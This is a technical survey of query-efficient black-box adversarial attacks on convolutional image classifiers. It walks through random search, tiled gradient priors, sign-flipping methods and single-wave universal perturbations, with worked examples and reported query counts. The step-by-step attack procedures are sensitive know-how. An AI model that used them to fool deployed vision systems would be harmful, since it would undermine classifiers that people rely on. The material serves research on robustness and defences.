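# Hand-designed image features in black-box attacks on image classifiers, and what they show about convolutional networks

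## Attacking an image classifier by queries, and why fixed features help

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Its prediction is the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately and slightly altered to make the prediction wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that barely visible changes could make deep neural networks misclassify images, and that the same change could also work on a second network trained on different data.

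Szegedy and colleagues had access to the network itself, so they could compute which alteration would do the most harm. An attacker who sees only the outputs has to search for one. Several of the most efficient searches build the alteration from simple patterns that a person chose beforehand, such as squares of one colour, stripes, waves or blocks. Researchers call such a family of patterns a prior, a basis or a sampling distribution, and "feature bank" is a convenient label for all of these. The designers had in mind convolutional networks, which were the dominant type of image classifier when most of this work appeared. The choice of patterns largely determines how many images the attacker must submit before one succeeds.

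### The threat model

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can only submit inputs, each counted as one query, and read the outputs. In a score-based attack, the outputs include the model's confidence in each class. In a decision-based attack, which is usually harder, the model returns only the predicted label. Hand-designed patterns have had most of their success in score-based attacks. NIST names reducing the number of queries as the primary challenge for black-box attacks.

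An untargeted attack succeeds when the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it predict one particular class that the attacker picked in advance, which takes far more queries. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) attacked Inception v3, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Their untargeted attack needed 197 queries on average and their targeted attack 4,584, with the same limit on how much the image could be altered.

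That limit needs a definition. Write x for the original image, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and δ for the perturbation, the list of amounts that the attacker adds. Two measures of its size are common:

- The infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. For δ = (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, 0.05) it is 0.05.
- The two norm is the square root of the summed squares. For the same δ it is √(4 × 0.0025) = 0.1.

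If the whole change goes into one pixel, δ = (0.1, 0, 0, 0), the two norm is still 0.1, but the infinity norm doubles. The attacker's budget, written ε, is the largest size allowed under whichever norm applies. An infinity-norm budget applies to each pixel value separately, so an attacker can change every value by the full ε. A two-norm budget is shared across all the values, so a larger change to one leaves less for the others. On ImageNet the usual budgets are 0.05 for the infinity norm and 5 for the two norm. Spread evenly over the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 input, a two-norm budget of 5 allows a change of just under 0.01 per value, about a fifth of what the infinity-norm budget allows. This is one reason why a good pattern under one norm may be a poor one under the other. Neither budget guarantees that the change will be invisible. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that an infinity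 norm of 0.05 leaves visible marks, and they had to reduce it to 4/255, about 0.016, to make the perturbations imperceptible.

The attacker also needs a number that shows whether a change has helped. The usual choice is the margin loss,

L(x) = f_y(x) − max f_k(x), with the maximum taken over all classes k other than y,

where f_k is the score for class k and y is the correct class. Suppose a photograph of a dog scores 0.70 for dog, 0.20 for wolf and 0.10 for cat. The margin is 0.50. If a perturbation brings dog down to 0.45 and wolf up to 0.48, the margin is −0.03, and the attack has succeeded. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) uses the same criterion: the attacker wins by reaching a negative margin and loses by running out of queries first.

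For targeted attacks, the natural counterpart is the highest score among the rival classes minus the target's score. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it wasted queries. They suspected that the top rival keeps changing from step to step, so that changes made against one rival undo changes made against another. They switched to the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the scores of all classes.

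### What a convolutional filter does

The first layer of a convolutional network applies filters to the image. A filter is a small grid of weights, say three by three, that the network learns in training. The network lays the grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the nine products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. It repeats this with the same weights at every position to produce a map of responses, and later layers apply further filters to such maps.

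A 3×3 filter whose left column is +1, middle column 0 and right column −1 detects vertical edges, because its products cancel on a flat patch but not on a vertical edge. The filter is linear before the nonlinear function is applied, so the perturbation δ shifts its sum by the filter's response to δ alone, whatever the image contains. A one-coloured square of height 0.05 shifts this sum by 0.15 along the square's vertical sides and by nothing inside it. A designer can reason in this way about which patterns are likely to disturb such a layer without knowing any of the attacked model's weights.

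Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this point in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a unit multiplies its input by weights w, a perturbation δ changes the result by the inner product of w and δ, the sum of the products of their matching entries. An infinity-norm budget of ε lets each input change by at most ε, so adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting it wherever the weight is negative increases the result most. With n inputs and an average weight magnitude of m, the increase is εmn. For a fixed ε, this grows with the number of pixels, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one if they all push the result in the same direction.

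### The price of a gradient

The gradient, g, gives the direction in which to push each pixel. It is a list of slopes, one per pixel value, and each slope is how fast the loss changes as that value changes. A white-box attacker computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. A black-box attacker can estimate a slope by changing one value slightly, submitting the image and comparing its loss with that of the original.

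Estimating a gradient one value at a time takes many queries because an image has so many values. An Inception v3 input is 299 pixels high and 299 wide with three colour channels, which makes 268,203 values. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gives the total for one gradient as 268,204 queries, one for each value and one for the starting point. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives 536,406 for the version that nudges each value both up and down. Either total covers only a single step, and a targeted attack may take hundreds. *ZOO* avoids making that many queries per step by estimating and updating a small batch of coordinates at a time, but the attack still needs many queries overall.

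However, an attacker needs only a rough estimate of the gradient's direction. Ilyas and colleagues took the true gradients of 1,000 random ImageNet images, kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the coordinates and gave the rest a random sign. One step of size 0.05 in the resulting direction still made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of the images. The practical problem is finding such a direction with few queries.

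One approach is to estimate the gradient from random directions instead of single pixels. NES (natural evolution strategies) shifts the whole image slightly along a set of random directions and averages the results. Ilyas and colleagues ran it with 100 queries per step under the infinity norm. The other approach is to use random search, without estimating the gradient. Both are in current use. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) builds on six score-based attacks, including NES from the first group and SimBA and Square Attack from the second.

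### Random search

Andriushchenko and colleagues trace random search, an optimisation method, to work by Rastrigin in 1963. It can be used to attack a classifier.

1. Choose a starting perturbation (the initialisation), add it to the image, submit the result and record the loss.
2. Draw a candidate change at random from the feature bank. The rule for drawing it, which fixes the odds of each shape, size, position and colour, is the proposal distribution.
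3. Add the candidate to the current perturbation, then trim the total so that it stays within the budget and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1.
4. Submit the new image and read off the loss.
5. If the loss has fallen, keep the change. Otherwise throw it away.
6. Return to step 2, unless the margin is negative or the queries have run out.

Each round uses one query. Only the loss in step 4 depends on the network, so the designer can use what they know about networks only in the first three steps, especially in the feature bank.

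The reason the feature bank matters so much is a piece of first-order calculus. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ⟨g, δ⟩,

where ⟨g, δ⟩ is the inner product of the gradient with the change. A candidate that is nearly perpendicular to g leaves the loss almost where it was and wastes the query. A candidate with a large inner product moves the loss a long way, and if it moves it in the wrong direction, the same pattern with its sign reversed would have been right. A good feature bank is therefore one whose members have inner products of large absolute value with the gradients that the attacker is likely to meet. Ilyas and colleagues define the goal of gradient estimation by the same inner product, so the two approaches differ less than their procedures suggest.

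Four pixels are enough to show the effect. Let g = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, and let the attacker change every pixel by +1 or −1. If all four changes share one sign, the inner product is +2 or −2, so its absolute value is 2. If the attacker draws the four signs independently, there are 16 equally likely outcomes. The absolute value is 2 in the two outcomes where all signs agree, 1 in the eight where they split three to one, and 0 in the six where they split evenly. The average is (2 × 2 + 8 × 1)/16 = 0.75. Both kinds of change have the same size under either norm. Since random search keeps only the changes that lower the loss, and each change is as likely as its reverse, the expected gain per query is half the average absolute value, which is 1 for equal signs and 0.375 for independent ones.

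The gap widens with the number of pixels. For 10,000 pixels with equal slopes and a gradient of length 1, equal signs give an inner product of 100, while independent signs give one with an average magnitude of about 0.8, hardly more than with four pixels. This is why plain noise makes a poor attack. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the expected inner product of zero-mean noise with any fixed direction is zero. In their experiment, an ordinary network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples cut this to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size only cut it to 86.2%, presumably because the noise rarely pointed in a harmful direction.

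But equal signs help only when the gradient's entries tend to share a sign. If the gradient is instead g = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, the equal-sign attacker gets an inner product of zero every time, while independent signs still average 0.75. A narrow feature bank does better on gradients that resemble its patterns and worse on the others. There is some support for using equal signs, since Ilyas and colleagues measured that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. This argument holds only for small changes to the image. Some successful attacks make large changes, and then the curvature of the loss also matters.

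For each family of patterns, we need to know what using it assumes about the network and how far experiments confirm that assumption. A low query count is not enough to answer either question. Gradients may line up with a pattern because of the network's filters, because natural images are smooth, or because training favoured certain features. A pattern may also have an advantage under the norm for reasons unrelated to the network. Separating these explanations takes an ablation (an experiment that changes only one design choice) or a test on a different kind of model.

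### Measures of success

The failure rate is the share of correctly classified images for which the attacker finds no adversarial example within the query limit. Papers on defences often report robust accuracy, the share of all images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. If a model gets 80% of images right and the attack fails on a quarter of those, its robust accuracy is 20%. For a single perturbation applied to many images, the usual measure is the fool ratio, the share of images whose predicted class changes.

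The results include both the mean and the median number of queries, which can differ widely because a few images that need many queries raise the mean. Against VGG-16-BN, another ImageNet network, Andriushchenko and colleagues report a mean of 31 queries and a median of 1, so at least half of the successful attacks needed only the starting pattern.

Both figures normally cover only successful attacks, which can make a weaker attack look more efficient. They include the many queries spent on a hard image if the attack succeeds, but leave that image out if it fails. Under the two norm on Inception v3, a version of SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack averaged 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. When Andriushchenko and colleagues kept only the images on which every attack in the comparison succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA averaged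 647.

Defences can produce a similar effect. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that distorts the scores the model returns. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the defence cut the success rate of Square Attack under the infinity norm from 99.4% to 30.7%. The mean number of queries also fell, from 112 to 11, because the attacks that still succeeded mostly did so within the first few queries.

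Query counts from different papers are also hard to compare. Javeri and colleagues ran Square Attack on an undefended ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, with an infinity-norm budget of 0.05, and needed 134 queries on average. Andriushchenko and colleagues had needed 73 with the same budget and architecture. Random variation between runs does not explain the gap, since ten repetitions of the original experiment with different seeds averaged 72 queries, with a standard deviation of 2. The later test also had a lower query limit, 1,000 instead of 10,000, which should have reduced its average. Different trained weights, test images or code might explain the gap. Comparisons are safest within one paper, on the same images and with failure rates reported alongside the query counts.

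## Blocks on a fixed grid

If neighbouring pixels have similar slopes, an attacker can treat each block of pixels as one unknown and has far fewer values to find. Ilyas and colleagues used this idea in an attack based on bandit optimisation, a method for choosing actions when only the result of the chosen action is visible. The attack keeps a running guess v of the gradient. In each round it draws a random direction u, uses two queries to compare v + δu with v − δu, where δ is a small step, and shifts v towards whichever fits the true gradient better. It then moves the image a little in the direction of v.

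Two assumptions, which the paper calls priors, let the attack estimate the gradient with fewer queries. The time prior is that the gradient changes little between steps, so the attack carries v over from one step to the next. The data prior is that the gradient is similar within small square tiles, so v needs only one entry per tile and colour channel. The attacker enlarges v to full size before adding it to the image. Tiles of 6 by 6 pixels reduce the 268,203 unknowns of an Inception v3 input to about 7,500.

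### Measuring the smoothness of the gradient

To check the data prior, Ilyas and colleagues took the true gradients of 5,000 random ImageNet images. They divided each gradient into tiles of k by k pixels, replaced the values in each tile with their mean, and enlarged the result to the original size. Then they computed the cosine similarity between the tiled gradient and the original. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

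The square of this cosine equals the fraction of the gradient's summed squares that remains after averaging within tiles. Suppose the slopes in a 2×2 tile are 3, 1, 2 and 2. Their squares sum to 18. Replacing each slope with the mean, 2, reduces that sum to 16, so the cosine is √(16/18), or about 0.94. If the slopes are 3, −1, 2 and −2, their squares also sum to 18, but the mean is 0.5. Averaging then reduces the sum to 1, and the cosine is about 0.24.

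The curve starts at 1 because one-pixel tiles change nothing, and larger tiles lose detail. Ilyas and colleagues found that the similarity stayed relatively high even for large tiles. Whether a similarity is high depends on the tile width k. If the slopes were independent random numbers with mean zero, averaging would retain about 1/k² of the summed squares, giving a cosine of about 1/k, or 0.17 for 6-pixel tiles.

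Tiles help the attacker if c, the similarity from the experiment, is greater than this same value, 1/k. An estimate from q random directions in d dimensions has a cosine of about √(q/d) with the true gradient. Tiles divide d by k² but limit the estimate to the part of the gradient that they retain, so the cosine becomes c·k·√(q/d). With 100 directions, the cosine is 0.019 without tiles and would be three times as large with 6-pixel tiles if their similarity were 0.5.

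However, a few numbers are not enough to describe the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues also expressed gradients in single pixels, wavelets (small localised waves) and principal components, and no small set of components accounted for most of the gradient in any of them.

### What tiles save

The following results are for Inception v3 with an infinity-norm budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The last column covers only the images on which NES succeeded.

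| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries | Mean queries, NES successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, time prior only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, time prior and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

The last two rows differ only in the tiles, which cut the mean number of queries by 37% and the failure rate by 60%. On the images that NES could also handle, the time prior saves 30% of the queries, and tiles save another 42% of what remains. The time prior's saving does not appear in the third column because that column also includes harder images on which the attack now succeeds. Tiles also cut the failure rate under the two norm, from 30.4% to 15.5%, so their benefit is not limited to the infinity norm.

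The saving depends on grouping pixels whose slopes agree, not just on having fewer unknowns. An attacker who grouped pixels at random, 36 to a group, would have just as few unknowns, but the groups would retain only about 1/36 of the summed squares, the level at which grouping saves nothing.

Andriushchenko and colleagues later found a bug in the bandit code, which selected test images by running the network without standardisation, a rescaling of pixel values used in its training. After they fixed this, the version with tiles did better than the original paper had reported, with 957 queries and a failure rate of 3.4% on Inception v3. On VGG-16-BN, the failure rate fell from 8.4% to 2.0%. They give no corrected figures for the version without tiles, so the estimate of what tiles save still comes from the original runs.

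### Searching only the corners

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) starts from the shape of the set of perturbations the budget allows. An infinity-norm budget applies to each pixel value separately, so the allowed perturbations of two values fill a square, and those of n values fill a box with 2ⁿ corners. At a corner, every value has changed by the full ε. Goodfellow and colleagues' rule, which adds or subtracts the full ε according to the sign of the gradient, always gives a corner, so the best perturbation in the first-order approximation is a corner.

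Moon and colleagues checked whether this holds beyond the approximation. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps and trims the result to the budget, until it converged on CIFAR-10 images. Most of the final changes were at +ε or −ε, and ImageNet gave similar results. Nearly black or white pixels are an exception, because the attacker has to trim their changes to keep the image valid. However, PGD under this norm uses only the sign of each slope, which itself pushes values towards the ends of their range. The experiment therefore shows that corners are a good place to look, but not how many adversarial examples lie elsewhere.

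An attacker who searches only the corners has just one sign to choose for each value. There are still far too many combinations to try, so Moon and colleagues combined corners with blocks. Their Parsimonious attack works on each colour channel separately:

1. Divide the channel into large blocks and set them all to −ε.
2. For each block, measure how much a switch to +ε would help.
3. Switch the most helpful block, then the next, for as long as switching helps.
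4. Switch back any block that now does better at −ε.
5. Split every block into four, let the parts inherit its sign, and return to step 2.

Switching one block can change the value of switching the others, so a strict search would remeasure every remaining block after each switch. The attack remeasures only the block at the top of its list and switches it if it is still the best. This shortcut chooses the same blocks as the strict search if the gain from a block can only shrink as others switch, a property called submodularity. Moon and colleagues show with a two-pixel counterexample that classifiers do not always have this property. Even so, their search without the shortcut reached slightly higher loss values than white-box PGD on CIFAR-10.

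One refinement step on an 8×8 image with a single channel shows how the splitting works. Let the attacker try to lower the margin, and suppose that the slopes of the margin, added up over each 2×2 block, are:

| | Columns 1–2 | Columns 3–4 | Columns 5–6 | Columns 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows 1–2 | +3 | +2 | −4 | −1 |
| Rows 3–4 | +2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Rows 5–6 | +1 | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| Rows 7–8 | +2 | +2 | +1 | −1 |

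The attack begins with 4×4 blocks. Their totals are +6 at the top left, −8 at the top right, +2 at the bottom left and −4 at the bottom right. With all four at −ε, the margin is 4ε above its original value. Switching the top-right block to +ε lowers the margin by 16ε, and switching the bottom-right block lowers it by another 8ε, to 20ε below its original value. Switching either block on the left would raise it.

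After the split there are sixteen 2×2 blocks, and three have inherited the wrong sign: the −1 at the top left, the −3 at the bottom left and the +1 at the bottom right. Switching their signs lowers the margin by 2ε, 6ε and 2ε, to 30ε below the original, which is the largest reduction possible with 2×2 blocks. Two thirds of this reduction came from testing the four large blocks, and the rest came from testing the sixteen small ones.

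On ImageNet the attack starts with 32-pixel blocks on a 256×256 grid, for a total of 192 blocks over the three channels. Moon and colleagues report that most attacks succeed early and rarely reach very fine blocks. On Inception v3 the attack averaged 722 queries and failed on 1.5% of images, compared with 1,030 queries and 5.1% for the bandit attack with tiles in the same test.

### Strips instead of squares

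SignHunter, the method in Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), also chooses one sign per pixel value. It starts with a list of signs and flips them all, keeping the flip if the loss improves. Then it flips the first half of the list, the second half, each quarter in turn, and so on down to single values. Each group is a run of consecutive entries rather than a square, so if the code lists the pixels row by row, the groups are horizontal strips.

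In the 8×8 example, where every sign starts at plus, flipping the whole image or either half raises the margin. Of the four two-row strips, only the bottom one lowers it when flipped. After seven trials the margin is 12ε below its original value, compared with 20ε after four trials of square blocks. The strips do worse here because they run across regions with opposite slopes. They would do well on a gradient that varied only from top to bottom.

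Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly say that SignHunter uses no prior knowledge of images. This is true of the rule for forming groups. But if all the starting signs are equal, an option their pseudocode suggests, each strip has a single sign and benefits from smooth gradients as a tile does. Running SignHunter with the pixels in shuffled order would show how much this matters, since shuffling would break up the strips and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

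If the first-order approximation holds, SignHunter is guaranteed to match a one-step white-box attack that uses the sign of every slope, but on ImageNet this takes about 536,000 queries. In practice, it needs far fewer to fool a classifier. The published version, *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2020), reports an average of 579 for a standard ImageNet model. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues on Inception v3, the mean was 471 and the median was 95. At 95 queries, SignHunter is still flipping sixty-fourths of the image, each containing about 4,190 values, the equivalent of fourteen full rows of one colour channel. So a very coarse pattern was enough for half of the images on which it succeeded.

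SignHunter loses much of its advantage under the two norm, because it always changes every value by the same amount. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a two-norm limit of 3 means it can change each of the 784 pixels by only about 0.1, while other attacks can make larger changes to the pixels that matter most. Under the same norm on ImageNet, the bandit attack needed fewer queries than SignHunter at success rates above roughly 35%.

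### Random tiles

Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, kept the tile size fixed and changed the search method. They used evolution strategies, which generate random variants of the current solution and learn from the better ones. The simplest strategy adds noise to the current best perturbation and keeps the result if it is at least as good. It doubles the size of the noise after a success and shrinks it by 16% after a failure, so the size holds steady when one trial in five succeeds. A more elaborate strategy, CMA-ES, also learns which tiles should change together. With 50 tiles per side, CMA-ES averaged 630 queries on Inception v3 and failed on 0.8% of images.

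Meunier and colleagues ran one of their methods, a simplified CMA-ES, in two versions. One allowed any value up to ε, and the other allowed only corners. Both used 30 tiles per side, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of using only corners.

| Network | Mean queries, any value | Mean queries, corners | Median, any value | Median, corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 533 | 424 | 189 | 20 |
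| ResNet-50 | 263 | 417 | 95 | 20 |
| VGG-16-BN | 174 | 211 | 55 | 2 |

Restricting the search to corners sharply reduced the median number of queries on all three networks but raised the mean on two of them, while success rates changed by less than one percentage point. Easy images needed fewer queries but hard ones needed more, which Meunier and colleagues attribute to the smaller set of perturbations available for hard cases. In targeted attacks with 50 tiles per side, the corner version succeeded on only 64.2% of images, against 94.0% for the unrestricted version. The Parsimonious attack also stays at the corners but reached 100% in the same comparison, so corners alone cannot be the cause of the lower success rate. It can split its blocks, while Meunier and colleagues' tiles stay the same size.

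The medians are low because many images need hardly any search once the pattern has a suitable scale. Meunier and colleagues set each tile to +ε or −ε by a coin toss and submitted the image once. At a budget of 0.05, this fooled the networks surprisingly often. In a related test, they tried up to 10,000 independent tiled patterns per image, with 30 tiles per side. They fooled Inception v3 on 37.9% of images, with a median of 6 queries for the successes. Thousands of random patterns failed on the other 62%, and for those images the attacker has to learn from the scores.

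### Does the smoothness come from the image or the network?

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the similar slopes to the images, in which nearby pixels tend to look alike. Their experiment establishes that the slopes are similar, but it doesn't establish the cause, because they measured slopes only for photographs on trained networks and varied neither.

The network must account for some of the gradient's smoothness. In a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient of the margin is the difference between the two sets of weights, which is the same for every image, so any smoothness in it comes from the weights. In a convolutional network, the image affects which units respond, and the gradient is a weighted sum of their filters, each placed where its unit responded. A filter whose weights all have the same sign contributes slopes of one sign across its patch, while the vertical-edge filter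 described earlier contributes slopes of opposite signs two pixels apart.

Meunier and colleagues found Inception v3 less sensitive to random tiles than ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN, although all three classify ImageNet photographs. They suggest that Inception's parallel filters of different sizes weaken the effect, because some sizes may respond less to a given tile. This is plausible, but the networks also differ in many other ways.

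The same number of tiles worked best for all three networks, even though Inception v3 takes images 299 pixels wide and the other two take images 224 pixels wide. The best tile was therefore about a third wider in pixels on Inception v3. If the width of the filters in pixels determined the best tile size, the best number of tiles should have differed. The constant number suggests that tile size matters relative to the objects in the picture. This is only weak evidence, because a network trained on larger images may also learn to respond to larger patterns.

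There is also some evidence that the dataset matters. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) tested perturbations made of a single wave across the image and found that most networks, except those for MNIST, were sensitive to some waves. Changes to single pixels had a fool ratio of almost 0% in every setting.

A cleaner test would measure the gradient's smoothness while varying one factor at a time. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) defines a suitable measure. It splits the gradient into waves, computes the share of the total power in each band of spatial frequencies, and averages these shares over a dataset. A smooth gradient has most of its power in the low-frequency bands. Comparing photographs with random noise on one network would show how much the image contributes, and comparing trained with untrained weights on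 the same photographs would show how much training contributes. Until someone makes these comparisons, the best interpretation is that the image and the network both contribute, in unknown proportions.

### What a fixed grid cannot represent

A fixed grid can also be misaligned with the gradient. If a row of eight pixels with slopes −1, −1, +1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1 is divided into two tiles of four, the slopes in each tile add up to zero, so changing either tile uniformly has no first-order effect. A tile of the same width shifted by two pixels would cover all four positive slopes, which add up to 4. The gradient is smooth enough for tiles of this size, but the boundaries are in the wrong places. Diagonal and curved regions cause the same problem, and some later attacks replace the tiles with segments that follow the content of the image.

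Splitting the tiles solves the problem but takes more queries. In the example, tiles of two pixels capture every slope. An attack that never splits its tiles has a permanent limit, which Meunier and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10 when they used CMA-ES to attack an adversarially trained network, one that had learned from attacked images. With 10 tiles per side, the attack succeeded on 30.4% of images and averaged 363 queries. With 20 tiles, it succeeded on 40.2% and averaged 1,676. With 32 tiles, one per pixel, the success rate did not rise, but the average rose to 2,311 queries. Even the Parsimonious attack cannot set every pixel separately on Inception v3, because it stretches a 256×256 grid over 299×299 pixels, so some neighbours always share a value.

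Tiles also fail when slopes alternate in sign within a tile, because the effects of changing every pixel in the same direction cancel out, as in the earlier four-pixel example. Andriushchenko and colleagues use an alternating pattern to show that their own squares have the same problem, even though they can move anywhere in the image. Free movement removes the alignment problem and further reduces the number of queries, but if positive and negative slopes form a checkerboard, the effects of a one-coloured 2×2 square cancel out wherever the attacker puts it.

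## Single waves and cosine patterns

The checkerboard that defeats a one-coloured square is a wave that changes sign at every pixel. Any image is a sum of waves, from this finest one to a slow fade across the whole picture. A feature bank of waves can therefore match both smooth and alternating gradients, if the attacker knows which spatial frequencies to try. Yusuke Tsuzuku and Issei Sato argued in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* that convolution itself makes a network sensitive to single waves.

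### How a wave passes through a convolution

The filter (1, 0, −1), which is one row of the vertical-edge filter described earlier, subtracts each pixel's right neighbour from its left one. In a row of eight pixels, the end pixels each lack a neighbour, so we treat the row as wrapping around, with the last pixel to the left of the first. The input 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 then gives the output 0, 2, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, −2, which is the same wave, twice as high and shifted by one pixel.

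The same happens to every wave and every filter. A filter adds up weighted, shifted copies of its input. Shifting a wave doesn't change its frequency, and waves of one frequency add up to another wave of that frequency. In matrix form, a wrap-around filter is a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above moved one place to the right. For a filter with weights (a, b, c) and a wave with k cycles across N pixels, the height of the wave is multiplied by

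|H(k)| = |a·e^(−iθ) + b + c·e^(iθ)|, where θ = 2πk/N.

For (1, 0, −1) this is 2|sin θ|. The table gives the factor for three filters on eight pixels.

| Cycles across the row | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | (−1, 2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.41 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.41 | 3.41 |
| 4 (alternating) | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Each filter has a different favourite frequency, so the most disturbing wave depends on the weights that the network has learned.

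Waves of different frequencies are the singular vectors of the convolution, so they are perpendicular and the filter scales each by its own factor. For a fixed L2 norm, the attacker changes the output most by putting the whole perturbation into the frequency with the largest factor. Changing a single pixel is less effective because it spreads the perturbation's power equally across all frequencies. With the filter (1, 0, −1), a single-pixel change of norm 1 produces an output of norm √2, while the best wave of norm 1 produces an output of norm 2.

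Each layer turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency, so the factors multiply from layer to layer. Five layers with this filter would enlarge the best wave 32 times and the single pixel about 16 times. Real layers also have many channels, which they mix without mixing frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that the most sensitive input to a stack of such linear layers is a single wave, with its own strength and phase in each colour channel. They extended the result to skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and to normalisation layers, which at test time only rescale the channels.

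### Stride, pooling and nonlinear layers

A layer with stride 2 computes its output only at every second position. On eight pixels, the cosine waves with one cycle and three cycles both have the values 1, 0, −1, 0 at every second pixel, so later layers cannot distinguish them. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that the most sensitive input to a layer with stride s is a combination of waves whose frequencies differ by multiples of N/s. For an image and a stride of 2, this combination has at most four frequencies. Average pooling, which replaces each patch with its mean, behaves the same way.

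Four frequencies is still a small number, but classifiers shrink the image repeatedly. A network that reduces each side of the image from 224 pixels to 7 can combine up to 32 × 32 = 1,024 frequencies, so its worst input may look nothing like a single wave.

Nonlinear functions are a larger gap in the argument. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. It turns 1, 0, −1, 0 into 1, 0, 0, 0, which is the sum of three frequencies: a constant, the original wave at half its height and an alternating wave. The proofs cover neither max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch and also mixes frequencies, nor the zeros that most networks add around the border in place of wrapping. A large disturbance in the hidden layers also may not change the predicted class. The linear analysis is a reason to expect sensitivity to waves, but experiments are needed to measure how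 much of it remains in a real network.

### One wave for every image

The single Fourier attack adds the same wave to all three colour channels and clips the result to valid pixel values. The attacker chooses only the wave's vertical and horizontal frequencies. To find a good pair, the attacker tries each candidate on a batch of images and counts how many predictions change, which requires only the predicted labels. The wave that changes the most predictions is a universal perturbation, since the attacker can add it to other images without searching again.

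Small filters make it easier to search for an effective frequency. The response of a three-weight filter changes slowly with the frequency k, so a filter that responds strongly to one wave also responds to waves of similar frequency. Tsuzuku and Sato observed this effect in 3×3 filters that they trained to respond to one chosen wave. An attacker who finds a fairly good frequency can therefore look for a better one nearby.

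The ImageNet tests used one frequency for all images and all four networks. They also included a version of the wave with each value replaced by +ε or −ε, according to its sign. The table gives the fool ratios.

| Network | Random noise, 10/255 | Wave, 10/255 | Sign of wave, 10/255 | Wave, 20/255 | Sign of wave, 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 8.2% | 34.6% | 44.1% | 62.3% | 74.1% |
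| ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 38.7% | 40.1% | 68.5% | 66.9% |
| VGG-16 | 11.5% | 49.7% | 53.3% | 76.3% | 79.0% |
| DenseNet | 9.5% | 36.8% | 39.5% | 63.5% | 62.5% |

Doubling the noise to 20/255 raised its fool ratio to between 14.9% and 19.7%, still less than half the weaker wave's. The best ready-made universal perturbations, which other researchers had optimised with access to trained networks, fooled 45.5% to 64.8% of images at 10/255. A single wave comes fairly close to that range without access to trained networks.

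Taking the sign improved the attack on all four networks at 10/255, but on only two at 20/255. The sign turns a smooth wave into a square one, which moves the perturbation to a corner of the infinity-norm box. For waves many pixels long, this makes the original frequency about 27% stronger and adds weaker waves at higher frequencies. The square wave's two norm is also √2 times as large, so an attacker limited by the two norm would need a higher limit to get the extra strength.

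### Convolution or data?

The comparison between single pixels and waves is fairer on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, so the near-zero fool ratios for single pixels support the Fourier argument less strongly than they seem to. Tsuzuku and Sato raised one pixel to its maximum value, which gives a two norm of at most √3, or about 1.73, in a colour image. Their wave of 10/255 on CIFAR-10 has a similar two norm, about 1.5. Their wave of 20/255 on ImageNet has a two norm of about 21, so a single pixel could not realistically have matched its effect.

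Removing convolution is a better test of its role. Tsuzuku and Sato trained a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit receives every pixel, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. In most cases it lacked the sensitive regions they found in convolutional networks trained on the same images, and it resisted waves better. The perceptron was also much shallower than most of the networks in the comparison, but depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because LeNet, a small and old convolutional network, changed its prediction on 63.3% of CIFAR-10 images.

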